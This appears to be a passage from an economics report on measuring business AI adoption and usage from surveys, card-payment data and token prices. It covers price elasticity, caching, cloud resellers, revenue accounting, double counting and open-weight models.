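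Informal use probably matters more. If two employees of a 300-person haulage company put $20 chatbot subscriptions on the company card, Ramp would count the company as an adopter. The person who answers the BTOS might say no, either because they do not know about the subscriptions or because they do not think two people drafting emails counts as business use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found signs of this problem. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, and some of the firms whose workers used AI had not formally adopted it.

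The two measures also cover different periods. A firm that pays for AI all year but uses it only for its quarterly accounts is an adopter in Ramp's index every month, while its BTOS answer depends on whether it used AI in the two weeks covered. Firms that rely on free or personal accounts, however, can answer yes to the BTOS without appearing in Ramp's data. Informal and occasional use could plausibly account for several points of the gap, but the bank data suggest that the makeup of Ramp's client base accounts for more.

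### Choosing a source

Allen recommends the BTOS for the share of American businesses that have adopted AI, the RPS for the share of workers who use generative AI, and the SBU as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work. These choices are sensible, but the BTOS rate is better read as a low estimate because it leaves out much informal use. A labour ministry that wants to know how many people's jobs involve AI should start with the RPS, because a firm counts as an adopter whether one employee uses AI or all of them do.

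Ramp's data are the better source for details that the surveys do not ask about every month, such as which provider a firm pays and how much it spends, but a poor source for the level of national adoption. The sources agree fairly well on the direction of change. The BTOS rate rose by 7.3 percentage points between November 2025 and early October 2026, Ramp's by 12.1 points in the year to September, and the RPS rate by 10.1 points in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If Ramp's rate rose sharply while the BTOS and RPS rates stayed flat, an overseer should first check whether Ramp had changed its sample or method.

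Matching Ramp's records with BTOS responses would show why their adoption rates differ. The BTOS samples 1.2 million firms and Ramp's data cover more than 85,000, so thousands of firms should be in both, though only about a tenth of those would have answered the survey. If around half of the Ramp clients that answered reported using AI, the gap would come mainly from the kinds of firms that use Ramp. If only a quarter did, the BTOS would be missing AI use that firms pay for.

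## How much AI use a dollar of spending represents

Firms that pay for AI can be counted without knowing prices, but estimating how heavily they use it from their spending requires price data, because prices differ widely between models and can change within weeks.

### Why spending can stay flat while use grows

Spending on metered AI is the price per token times the number of tokens. Its response to a price change depends on the price elasticity of demand, written here as e, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Let A stand for everything else that affects demand, such as better models and newly discovered uses:

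```
spending = price × quantity
quantity = A × price^(−e)
change in log(spending) = change in log(A) + (1 − e) × change in log(price)
```

If A stays constant, a price change moves log spending by (1 − e) times the change in log price. At an elasticity of one, that product is zero, so use grows and spending stays flat. The table shows the effect of halving the price:

| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in spending |
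|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | -29% |
| 1 | +100% | none |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

The same arithmetic applies to price rises. According to Willison (2026), Google scheduled the price of its Gemini 4 Carbon model to double on 1 December 2026, from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $10 to $20 per million output tokens. With an elasticity of 0.7, customers would use 38% fewer tokens and spend 23% more. An overseer who saw only the payments would conclude that use had grown.

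A firm with a fixed AI budget has an elasticity of exactly one, because it spends the same amount whatever the price. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Uber capped employees' AI use after spending its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four months. If more firms set such caps, payments will be a better measure of budgets than of use.

### Estimates of the elasticity

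Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the price elasticity of demand with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells API access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices. The economists compared these hosts using 32,539 daily observations, allowing for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. When a host cut its price by 1%, its token use rose by about 1.11%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.5%, so if a host halved its price, spending on it could change by anything from a 20% fall to a 45% rise.

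That figure probably overstates how much total AI use responds to price. A host that cuts its price can win customers from another host of the same model, which raises its own volume but not the total. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response may come from routing rather than customers' decisions. The estimate covers only open-weight models because closed models cost nearly the same wherever they are sold.

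Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They allow that the effect could be larger over several years, because firms need time to find new uses for cheap AI. A simpler version of their calculation, which ignores differences in quality between models, gives an elasticity of only 0.55. They consider this estimate biased because better models tend to be more expensive and more popular.

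*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates a price elasticity of about 0.7 for the typical model, using OpenRouter data that include closed models. It compares different models' prices and market shares while holding measured capability constant, so the estimate is too low if expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss. The true figure is probably higher, because a seller facing an elasticity below one could earn more by raising its price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, also describes overall demand as inelastic, though it found some evidence that very cheap, fast models led people to use AI for far more tasks.

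None of these studies measures the elasticity of all business AI use, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers who can switch models easily. Even so, the estimates make it unsafe to assume that spending will rise when a price cut increases use.

Over longer periods, growth in A matters more than the response to price. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* reports that token use among businesses with connected accounts grew by 1,001% between January 2025 and April 2026, while their spending grew by 497%. These increases, about 11-fold and sixfold, imply that the average price per token fell by 46%. If the price cut had caused all the growth in use, the elasticity would have been almost 4, far above any estimate. Most of the growth must have had other causes, such as more capable coding agents or more firms connecting their accounts. The growth in spending was a sign that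 use was rising quickly, but it understated the increase by nearly half.

### Ramp's token data for September and October 2026

Ramp's Token Spend Management product records how many tokens clients use and what they pay for them. Ramp found that total token spending was 8.9% higher in the week ending 23 October 2026 than in the week ending 25 September, and token volume was 37.1% higher. The average price per token therefore fell by about 21%.

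Ramp also publishes each provider's share of the totals. OpenAI's share of spending fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. If total spending was 100 in the September week, it was 108.9 four weeks later, so payments to OpenAI in this sample fell about 14%, from 44.2 to 38.2. By the same calculation, the volume its customers used rose about 27%, from 40.2 to 51.0.

The table repeats the calculation for Anthropic and compares the implied prices with the blended prices that Ramp publishes:

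| Provider | Spending | Volume | Price change implied by totals and shares | Price change Ramp published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | -13.5% | +26.9% | -31.8% | -42.4% |
| Anthropic | +28.4% | +46.1% | -12.1% | -15.7% |
| Both together | +9.0% | +38.1% | -21.1% | -26.8% |

The two price columns should match, and rounding is too small to explain the differences. The spending figures appear to be the source. Weighting the two companies' published prices by their published volume shares gives the published joint price to within a cent. But multiplying price by volume gives a 27% fall in spending on OpenAI instead of 14%, and 1% growth for the two companies together instead of 9%. One possible reason is that the spending totals include charges that do not depend on tokens, such as fees for web searches. Ramp does not mention the difference in its method notes.

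The result also depends heavily on the starting week. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) gave Ramp's effective prices on 9 September as 48 cents per million tokens for OpenAI and 90 cents for Anthropic. Ramp's dashboard shows 80 and 73 cents for the week ending 25 September, and 46 and 61 cents for the October week. Either OpenAI's price jumped by two-thirds in about two weeks and then fell back, or Ramp revised the series. Measured from 9 September, OpenAI's price fell by 4% and Anthropic's by 32%, which reverses the order in the table. The monthly growth in October token spending that Kharazian reported, 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic, also differs from these figures.

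Such swings may occur partly because very few firms account for most of the spending. In April 2026 the median firm in this sample spent $2,246 on tokens, and the average was $140,842. Ramp's published percentiles imply that the top 1% of firms accounted for at least 57% of the spending, even if every other firm spent the maximum for its bracket. If one large customer moved its coding agents from OpenAI to Anthropic, both companies' shares could visibly change. Ramp warns that the token sample covers only clients that use this product and is not representative of AI spending on its platform.

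Other groups of customers have seen different prices. *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026), by the market data company YipitData, combines OpenRouter traffic with records from large companies that buy models through cloud platforms. It reports that effective prices fell by only 6% from January to May 2026. OpenRouter's blended price had fallen by about 15% by the end of March, while the large companies' prices barely changed. An overseer who used OpenRouter's average price to convert a bank's cloud bill into tokens would probably overestimate the bank's use.

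### Input, output and cached tokens

A blended price averages over tokens that cost very different amounts. Providers charge one rate for input, the text a customer sends, and a higher one for output, the text the model generates. Demirer and colleagues also distinguish reasoning tokens, which a model generates while it works through a problem, and cached tokens. Cached tokens, the cheapest type, are input that the provider has already processed and stored, such as the instructions an agent sends again at every step.

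At the November 2026 list prices that Willison gives for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a million tokens cost $8 as new input, $0.40 as cached input and $40 as output. The two workloads below use that model:

| Workload | Cached input | New input | Output | Cost per million tokens | Tokens for $1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that rereads its files | 90% | 8% | 2% | $1.80 | 800 million |
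| Report writer with new material each time | 0% | 80% | 20% | $14.40 | 100 million |

The coding agent uses eight times as many tokens as the report writer for the same money, but it generates 16 million tokens of output, compared with the report writer's 20 million. The first firm therefore uses AI more heavily if the overseer cares about how much text is processed, but not if the overseer cares about how much is produced.

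Cached tokens probably make up most of the volume in Ramp's data. In April 2026, businesses paid an average of $0.62 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a list price of $3 per million input tokens. Ramp attributes the gap to caching, which YipitData estimates cuts input costs by roughly 90%, or to about $0.30 for this model. If caching were the only discount, cached input would have to make up at least 88% of all tokens to bring the average down to $0.62, and a larger share once output tokens, which cost more, are counted. Part of the 37.1% rise in volume between September and October may therefore come from agents rereading the same text more often.

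The price per token can also depend on prompt length. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones, so a firm that starts sending longer documents can pay five times as much per input token without changing models.

Discounts, by contrast, make estimates based on list prices too low. At a list price of $8 per million tokens, an $80,000 bill for new input corresponds to 10 billion tokens, but if the customer negotiated 20% off, the same bill covers 12.5 billion. Large customers are the most likely to have such contracts and account for most of the volume, so list prices will tend to understate use where it is heaviest. Prepaid credit also introduces a timing error, because customers pay before they use the tokens.

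### The choice of model

The average price can fall because providers cut their prices or because customers move to cheaper models. Kharazian told Roytburg that both happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and some companies made mid-priced models the default for their staff. According to Ramp, the share of tokens going to the most advanced models fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September.

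The two causes mean different things for oversight. Suppose a firm buys 100 million tokens of an advanced model at $5 per million and 100 million of a basic one at $1 per million, for a total of $600. The next month, at the same prices, it spends $600 on 60 million tokens of the advanced model and 300 million of the basic one. Total volume has risen by 80% and the average price per million tokens has fallen from $3 to $1.67, while use of the advanced model has fallen by 40%. An overseer concerned about the most capable systems would want to know about that 40% drop, which total spending, total volume and the average price don't show.

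The price difference between open-weight and closed models is especially large. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score on an index of benchmark results. In regressions that also adjust for features such as the length of text a model can handle, they estimated a discount of 85% to 91%. At a 90% discount, $1,000 buys as many tokens from an open-weight model as $10,000 buys from a closed model with the same measured capability. A firm that switches from closed to open could therefore cut its spending by 90% and still do the same work. If it paid a hosting company to run the model, those payments would still reflect some of this use, but if it ran the model on its own computers, it would make no per-token payments.

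The benchmarks may miss differences in quality, which would help explain why open-weight models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 despite their low prices. The discount also varies between models. Willison reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it promised to release by 4 November 2026, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation, scored Kimi at 55, Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. A single 90% adjustment would therefore be wrong for many pairs of models.

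Even when a model's price per token is known, the cost of a task is not, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Opus 5.5 cost 60% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, yet Artificial Analysis paid $8,708 to run its tests on Opus and $5,324 on Astra. If the mix of token types was similar, Opus used about four times as many tokens as Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53, the same as Astra, but the tests cost $2,407 on Argon, at its launch price, and $13,129 on Fable. A firm could therefore pay more than five times as much for one model as for another that is equally capable.

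The price of a task also depends on how much effort the customer requests. In one of Willison's standard tests, a model draws a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" setting and 88.71 cents at the maximum. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes how a dishonest provider could increase the bill by making a model give longer answers than necessary, even while counting tokens honestly. A customer's own employees can also inflate token use. Axios reports that Amazon shut down an internal ranking of employees by token use after some of them ran throwaway tasks to climb it.

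Economists usually convert spending into quantity by dividing it by a price index, but for AI the result depends on the index. Zhang and colleagues calculated three for OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. The last column shows what each would imply if a sector's spending stayed flat for a year:

| Price index | Annual change | Implied change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Same models over time, weighted by tokens | about +11% | -10% |
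| Average price paid per token | -17% | +20% |
| Price for a given level of capability | -71% | +245% |

The first index rises because two popular models became more expensive after low introductory prices. The third falls steeply because new models offer more capability for the money. The average price paid falls much less because buyers put part of the savings toward better models. An overseer should use the second index to estimate the volume of text and the third to estimate how much capability firms are buying. The third is more uncertain because it relies on benchmarks to measure capability.

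### Seat subscriptions and metered use

*How Organizations Use AI*, OpenAI's August 2026 study of ChatGPT Enterprise, gives the best available indication of how far use could outgrow the fixed fees of seat subscriptions. Companies buy and manage this version of ChatGPT centrally for their staff. Its customers' output tokens grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had adopted it by June 2025.

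For every 100 tokens of output in June 2025, there were about 700 in March 2026, roughly 400 from the earlier adopters and 300 from newer customers. Half of the growth therefore came from firms that were already paying. If those firms had a fixed fee and the same number of seats throughout, their payments would not have risen. Some of them probably bought more seats, which would have raised their bills. The study reports messages, active users and output tokens but not fees, so it cannot show how far payments lagged behind use.

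Use also accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers, regardless of when they had adopted. The study suggests that something affected them all at once, such as an improvement in the product. An overseer would want to notice such a surge, but payments for fixed-price seats would not have revealed it.

The number of seats is also an imperfect measure of AI use, because use varies among employees and firms. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer than average. Larger customers used ChatGPT Enterprise less per employee than smaller ones.

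OpenAI employees and paid contractors wrote the study, and outsiders cannot check its records. The study leaves out API use, personal accounts and OpenAI's other plans. It also counts only output, so its growth rates are not comparable with Ramp's token volumes, which include input. Even so, a fourfold rise in nine months is large enough that seat payments alone should not be used to measure how heavily firms use AI.

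Spending also changes when providers change how they charge. Axios reports that GitHub moved its Copilot coding assistant to usage-based billing in 2026, and that heavy users were surprised by the real cost of their work. Suppose a company pays $2,000 a month for 100 seats whose metered use would cost $6,000. When the provider switches to metered billing, the company's recorded spending triples even if its programmers use the assistant as much as before. They may then cut back to save money, leaving spending higher than before the switch but use lower.

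API credits included in subscriptions can also lower recorded spending. In October 2026, according to Willison, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving subscribers on $100, $200 and $500 monthly plans API credits equal to the plan's price, so a firm that used to pay $200 for a subscription and $200 for API use could now pay $200 in total. Ramp has begun tracking subscriptions, coding agents and token purchases separately, which should make such shifts easier to spot.

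If AI companies charged by results, spending could stop tracking token use altogether. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September 2026 that she would like enterprise customers to pay only for completed work. Unlike a token count, a bill for 5,000 resolved customer complaints would show what the AI did, but it would not show whether the system used a small model for a few seconds on each complaint or an advanced one for an hour.

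### What a monitor would need to convert dollars into use

To turn a payment into an estimate of use, a monitor would need four pieces of information that a card statement rarely contains:

| Information | Why the monitor needs it |
|---|---|
| Model | List prices differ 80-fold between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Token type | On GPT-6.2 Astra, output costs 100 times as much as cached input |
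| Price paid | Discounts and introductory offers make list prices misleading |
| Contract form | Only metered charges rise and fall with tokens |

For metered use, the conversion is then simple. The monitor divides the spending on each model and token type by the price the customer paid for it, and adds up the results:

```
tokens = sum over models m and token types k of [ spending(m,k) / price paid(m,k) ]
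```

Suppose a firm pays $8,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra at list price. If the bill shows $4,000 for output, $3,200 for new input and $800 for cached input, the firm used 2.5 billion tokens: 100 million of output, 400 million of new input and 2 billion of cached input. A monitor who knew only the total bill and divided it by Ramp's October blended price of $0.56 per million tokens would estimate 14.3 billion, nearly six times the actual number.

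A third party can collect much of this information. Ramp's product, for example, records the provider and model behind each charge. But Ramp's clients agree to connect their accounts, and a regulator would need similar consent or a legal power to request the records.

Seat subscriptions have no per-token price, so the monitor cannot convert the fee into tokens. The bill shows at most the number of seats, and the monitor would need the provider or the customer to report how many users were active and how many tokens they used. If contracts for completed work become common, the monitor would also need to know how many tasks the system completed and which model it used.

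## Purchases through cloud platforms, resellers and bundled software

An analyst must recognise that a payment is for AI before converting it into tokens. Many AI payments are hard to recognise because they go to a company other than the model provider. Sacra, which researches private companies, notes that developers can access Anthropic's Claude models through Anthropic's own API or a cloud platform (Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry). They can also build the models into products they sell.

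### One model bought three ways

Suppose an insurer uses Claude to summarise claims, and the tokens cost $1,000 a month however it buys them. It could pay Anthropic by card. It could buy them through Bedrock, the platform through which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Claude to companies (Fortune, 2026), and the $1,000 would be part of, say, a $30,000 cloud bill. Or it could subscribe to claims software for $5,000 a month, and the software company would pay Anthropic $1,000 for the tokens.

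| Route | Payee on the insurer's record | What a payment panel would count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | $1,000 |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | $1,000 if a line item identifies the AI service; otherwise nothing, or $30,000 if the panel treats AWS as an AI seller |
| Claims software | The software company | $5,000 if the company is on the panel's list of AI sellers; otherwise nothing |

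The insurer uses the same amount of AI in each case, but its recorded AI spending ranges from nothing to $30,000. Ramp reads line items, so it can find the Bedrock charge if the client uploads a detailed enough bill. JPMorganChase classifies payments by provider, so it has to count either all of a firm's payments to AWS or none of them.

These errors affect estimates of spending more than estimates of paid adoption. A company that uses Bedrock probably also has a few chatbot subscriptions, and one is enough to count it as an adopter. Payment panels probably understate AI spending more for large firms than for small ones, because large firms often have a cloud contract to which they can add AI.

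Indirect purchases can also hide dependence on one supplier. Suppose that of 100 insurers, 40 pay Anthropic directly, 30 buy Claude through Bedrock and 30 use software built on Claude. A panel that includes only direct payments would show 40% of the insurers depending on Anthropic, but all 100 would be affected if Anthropic withdrew the model. A technical failure at one cloud platform, by contrast, might affect only the firms that buy through it.

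### Gross and net revenue

Model providers' reported revenue is harder to use as a check on how much a panel misses because the two largest providers count cloud sales differently. Anthropic uses gross reporting. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the platform's cut as an expense, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* describes. OpenAI uses net reporting for certain partner sales, recording only its own share, which Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, puts at about 20 cents per dollar.

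US accounting rules allow both methods. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anthropic kept its method in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it filed in October. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the prospectus reports revenue gross and books the cloud marketplaces' fees as an expense.

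The two methods can make the same panel look much better for one provider than for the other. Suppose customers of two providers each spend $100 million directly and $100 million through a cloud platform, and a panel captures every direct payment but no cloud payments:

| | Provider reporting gross | Provider reporting net, with a 20% share |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' total spending | $200 million | $200 million |
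| Spending in the panel | $100 million | $100 million |
| Reported revenue | $200 million | $120 million |
| Panel as a share of reported revenue | 50% | 83% |

The panel misses half of the spending on both providers, but an analyst who compared it with reported revenue would conclude that it covered the second provider far better. If a customer moved $10 million of direct purchases to the cloud, the panel would show a $10 million fall for either provider. The first provider's revenue would not change, while the second's would fall by $8 million.

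Axios reports annualised revenue of more than $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower Anthropic's figure by 6–10%, which would leave it $19–21 billion ahead. That adjustment helps investors compare how much money each company keeps. An overseer measuring deployment needs to know what customers paid, and so should adjust OpenAI's figure upwards instead.

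That adjustment could be larger. If OpenAI keeps 20 cents per dollar, each $1 billion it records from such sales represents $5 billion of customer spending, or $4 billion more than it records. To close the whole $25 billion gap, OpenAI would have to record about $6.3 billion from these sales, and customers would have to spend about $31 billion a year through partners. That seems high for a company with $40 billion in revenue, so Anthropic's customers probably spend more than OpenAI's, but the difference could be much smaller than $19 billion.

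Revenue figures and panel totals must also cover the same period. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But its revenue over the 12 months to September was only about $35.3 billion, based on that article and earlier figures in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Dividing a panel's 12-month total by the annualised figure would make the panel's coverage appear to be about half its actual level.

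### The size of the cloud channel

The 6–10% figure also gives a rough idea of how much of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud platforms. Switching to net reporting would remove only the platforms' cut, so:

```
fall in revenue = cloud share of revenue × platforms' cut
```

The cloud share therefore depends on the size of the cut:

| Platforms' average cut | Implied cloud share of Anthropic's revenue |
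|---|---|
| 15% | 40–67% |
| 20% | 30–50% |
| 30% | 20–33% |
| 50% | 12–20% |

If cloud platforms take a cut of 20% to 30%, between a fifth and a half of Anthropic's revenue would come through them. A panel that covers only direct payments would miss all of this revenue. This estimate of the share relies on one unnamed source and an assumed cut, so it shows only that the channel is probably large.

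Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in first-half revenue came from enterprise customers who paid by usage. If cloud platforms sell Claude only in this way, about 80% is a loose upper limit on their share of Anthropic's first-half revenue.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or for their products, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). A payment from Amazon to Anthropic could therefore cover requests from Bedrock customers, use by Amazon's own programmers or an AI feature in an Amazon product.

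Amazon may settle some of what it owes Anthropic without transferring money. It holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic, and when they fall due, it can choose to recover the money by reducing what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If Amazon owed $500 million for a month's use and deducted $300 million, bank records would show a transfer of only $200 million. The deduction wouldn't affect Bedrock customers' payments to Amazon, so those payments are a better measure of use than transfers between the two companies.

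### Counting the same use twice

Measured AI spending can be too low when firms buy through cloud platforms and too high when they buy through AI software companies. For example, a coding-tool company buys tokens from a model provider and sells its customers a finished tool. A panel that includes both the company's payments for tokens and its customers' payments for the tool counts some of the same use twice.

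Consider three firms' payments in one month:

| Payer | Payee | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Coding-tool company | $1,000 | Its programmers' use |
| Coding-tool company | Model provider | $600 | Tokens for the bank's requests |
| Coding-tool company | Model provider | $50 | Its own staff's use |
| Retailer | Model provider | $400 | Its own staff's use |

The payments add up to $2,050, but the $600 is a cost of supplying the tool for which the bank has already paid $1,000. Subtracting such intermediate purchases leaves the spending of the firms that actually use the AI:

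```
final spending = all AI payments − payments for AI that the buyer resells
               = $2,050 − $600
               = $1,450
```

The model provider's receipts, $1,050, also count each use once, but they leave out the $400 that the coding-tool company keeps for its costs and profit. Final spending is therefore the better measure of what firms pay for AI, while the provider's receipts track the number of tokens firms use more closely.

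Estimates from a small panel also double-count spending, even though the panel will seldom include both the bank and its supplier. A random tenth of firms will make about a tenth of each kind of payment, so multiplying their total by ten will still give about $2,050 for every $1,450 of final spending.

Companies that build AI models into their own products can account for a large part of a provider's sales. The coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot supplied nearly a quarter of the revenue Anthropic reached in 2025. Rijo reports that Anthropic had about 250 customers that each brought in more than $10 million over 12 months, more than 1,900 above $1 million and more than 11,900 above $100,000. These counts do not separate such companies from final users, so a bank and a coding-tool company with the same bill would be in the same group.

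Double counting does not affect paid adoption, because each payer counts once, but it can badly distort spending intensity. A small start-up that buys tokens for its customers can rank among Ramp's top 1% of payers by spending per employee, so some firms in that group may be AI suppliers rather than heavy users.

The distortion may also change over time, which would affect growth rates. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a market report from a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, estimates that spending on AI labs' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on other coding tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. Suppose the other toolmakers spent 40% of their revenue on models in both years. Adding those purchases to customers' spending would have overstated the total by 31% in the first year and 12% in the second. The double-counted total would have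 grown about 6.5-fold, compared with about 7.6-fold for customers' spending alone.

An analyst could correct most of this by excluding the API bills of companies that sell AI products. In the example above, that would remove $650 rather than the correct $600, because it would also exclude the coding-tool company's own use. The estimate would be $1,400, about 3% too low.

### AI included in general software

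Many firms get AI as part of software they bought for other reasons. Ramp found in December 2025 that 4.3% of businesses paid Google for AI and 36.8% paid OpenAI. It warned that it was probably undercounting firms that used Google's Gemini at no extra charge through their Workspace plans.

The effect on overall paid adoption depends on how many of those firms also bought AI elsewhere. A firm that used Gemini in Workspace and paid for ChatGPT was already counted as an adopter. At the time, 53.4% of the businesses in Ramp's index had no recorded AI payment. If a fifth of them used AI in their office software, the share of businesses with access to AI through a paid product would have been about 57% instead of 46.6%. The error in Ramp's figure for Google could be much larger, because that figure omits every firm that used Gemini only through Workspace, including those that paid for other AI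 products.

Counting every Google Workspace payment as AI spending would overstate AI spending. A firm with 50 users at $20 each per month would appear to spend $1,000 a month on AI even if none of them had ever opened Gemini. Where a seller offers the same plan with and without AI, the price difference is a reasonable estimate of what the customer pays for the AI. If the seller instead adds AI to every plan and raises all prices by $2, every customer pays more, and only the seller's activity records would show who uses the AI.

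Bundled software can hide the model provider too. Rework, a software company, argues on its blog that firms using Salesforce's AI features are Anthropic customers, perhaps without realising it. It points to Salesforce's stake of roughly $5 billion in Anthropic, but a shareholding does not show which model handles a request. A software company can also change models without changing its customers' bills, so a regulator that identified the model provider once could not assume it would stay the same.

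Stevens left some Google and Microsoft spending out of his freelance study because of the same difficulty. Leaving it out is reasonable in a study of specialised AI purchases, but a regulator that did the same would miss AI in some of the most widely used office software.

### Finding the indirect purchases

Itemised cloud bills would be the easiest remedy. For the insurer, a line item for Bedrock would separate $1,000 of AI spending from $29,000 of other cloud services. If the line also named the model and gave the number of tokens of each type, an analyst could credit the purchase to Anthropic and measure use directly. But the panel would have to collect the full bill, which would still not reveal the model inside the claims software.

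Reports from resellers could cover many more buyers, since a few cloud companies handle purchases for a very large number of firms. Each reseller could report, by industry, how many customers bought each provider's models, how much they spent and how many tokens they used. It would need to separate resales from its own use. Regulators would also need a rule for sales that two companies record. If Anthropic and Amazon both reported the insurer's $1,000 purchase, a regulator adding up their reports would count $2,000. The simplest rule would be for the company that bills the customer to report the sale.

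Existing financial filings are a poor substitute. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. It identified 18 relationships, but both sides named only four of them. Neither Microsoft nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, named Anthropic in its 2026 filings. Alphabet referred to "a private company", although Anthropic had committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google.

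Alphabet probably did not name Anthropic because the sums are small relative to its revenue. Anthropic's commitment to Google works out at about $16.5 billion a year, or about 4% of Alphabet's revenue. Most companies in the comparison that did name Anthropic had commitments from it worth at least 39% of their revenue, though Amazon's were worth 1.5%. The comparison covers supply and investment, but the same reasoning probably applies to resale. Sales of Claude could be important to thousands of customers and still be too small for a cloud company to describe to its shareholders. A reporting duty for AI oversight would therefore need its own threshold, such as the number of customers or the volume of tokens sold.

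Tracing purchases by model identifier would go further. Each request to a model provider's API includes the model's name, and each company in the supply chain could pass that name on to its customer. The insurer's software bill would then list the Claude model that wrote the summaries and the number of tokens it used. An analyst could combine direct, cloud and bundled purchases of the same model and use the token counts to remove double counting.

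This remedy would also be the most demanding. Thousands of software companies would have to keep the records, and some would regard their choice of model as a trade secret. A product that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an advanced model would need several entries on each bill. Analysts would have to keep their lists of models current. According to Cape Fear Advisors, models released in the six months to 30 September 2026 brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so a list drawn up at the end of March would have missed most of that quarter's sales. If every identifier included the provider's name, analysts could measure dependence on suppliers without a current list, but they would still need one to track the most capable models.

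A regulator could start with the largest software suppliers to the industry it supervises. A hospital regulator, for instance, could ask the main suppliers of medical records software which models they use and how many hospitals have turned on the AI features. The answers would cover purchases that even a complete set of the hospitals' bank records would not identify, though they would not provide a monthly spending series.

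## AI use that leaves no payment to a model provider

A firm can use AI without paying a model provider. It can run open-weight models on its own or rented machines, its employees can use free or personal accounts, and an AI developer can use its own models. Sometimes a payment exists but is recorded under someone other than the actual user. When a hospital uses AI built into its medical records software, for example, the software company pays the model provider.

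### Open-weight models' share of use

The best evidence on open-weight models comes from gateways, services that pass a customer's requests to many models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens that passed through its marketplace in the year to November 2026. Open-weight models processed 31% of tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending because open models are much cheaper.

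Data from another gateway show that such a change can be almost invisible in spending. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June, while their share of spending stayed below 4%. By August they had 56% of tokens and 14% of estimated spending, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported in October that their share of tokens had passed 70% for the first time. Vercel counts only models from four Chinese developers as open-weight, so the true shares on its gateway are probably a little higher.

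Large companies seem to use open models less, though their use is also growing fast. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens at Databricks, which sells data and AI software to companies, rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Databricks calculates this share from the models it hosts itself.

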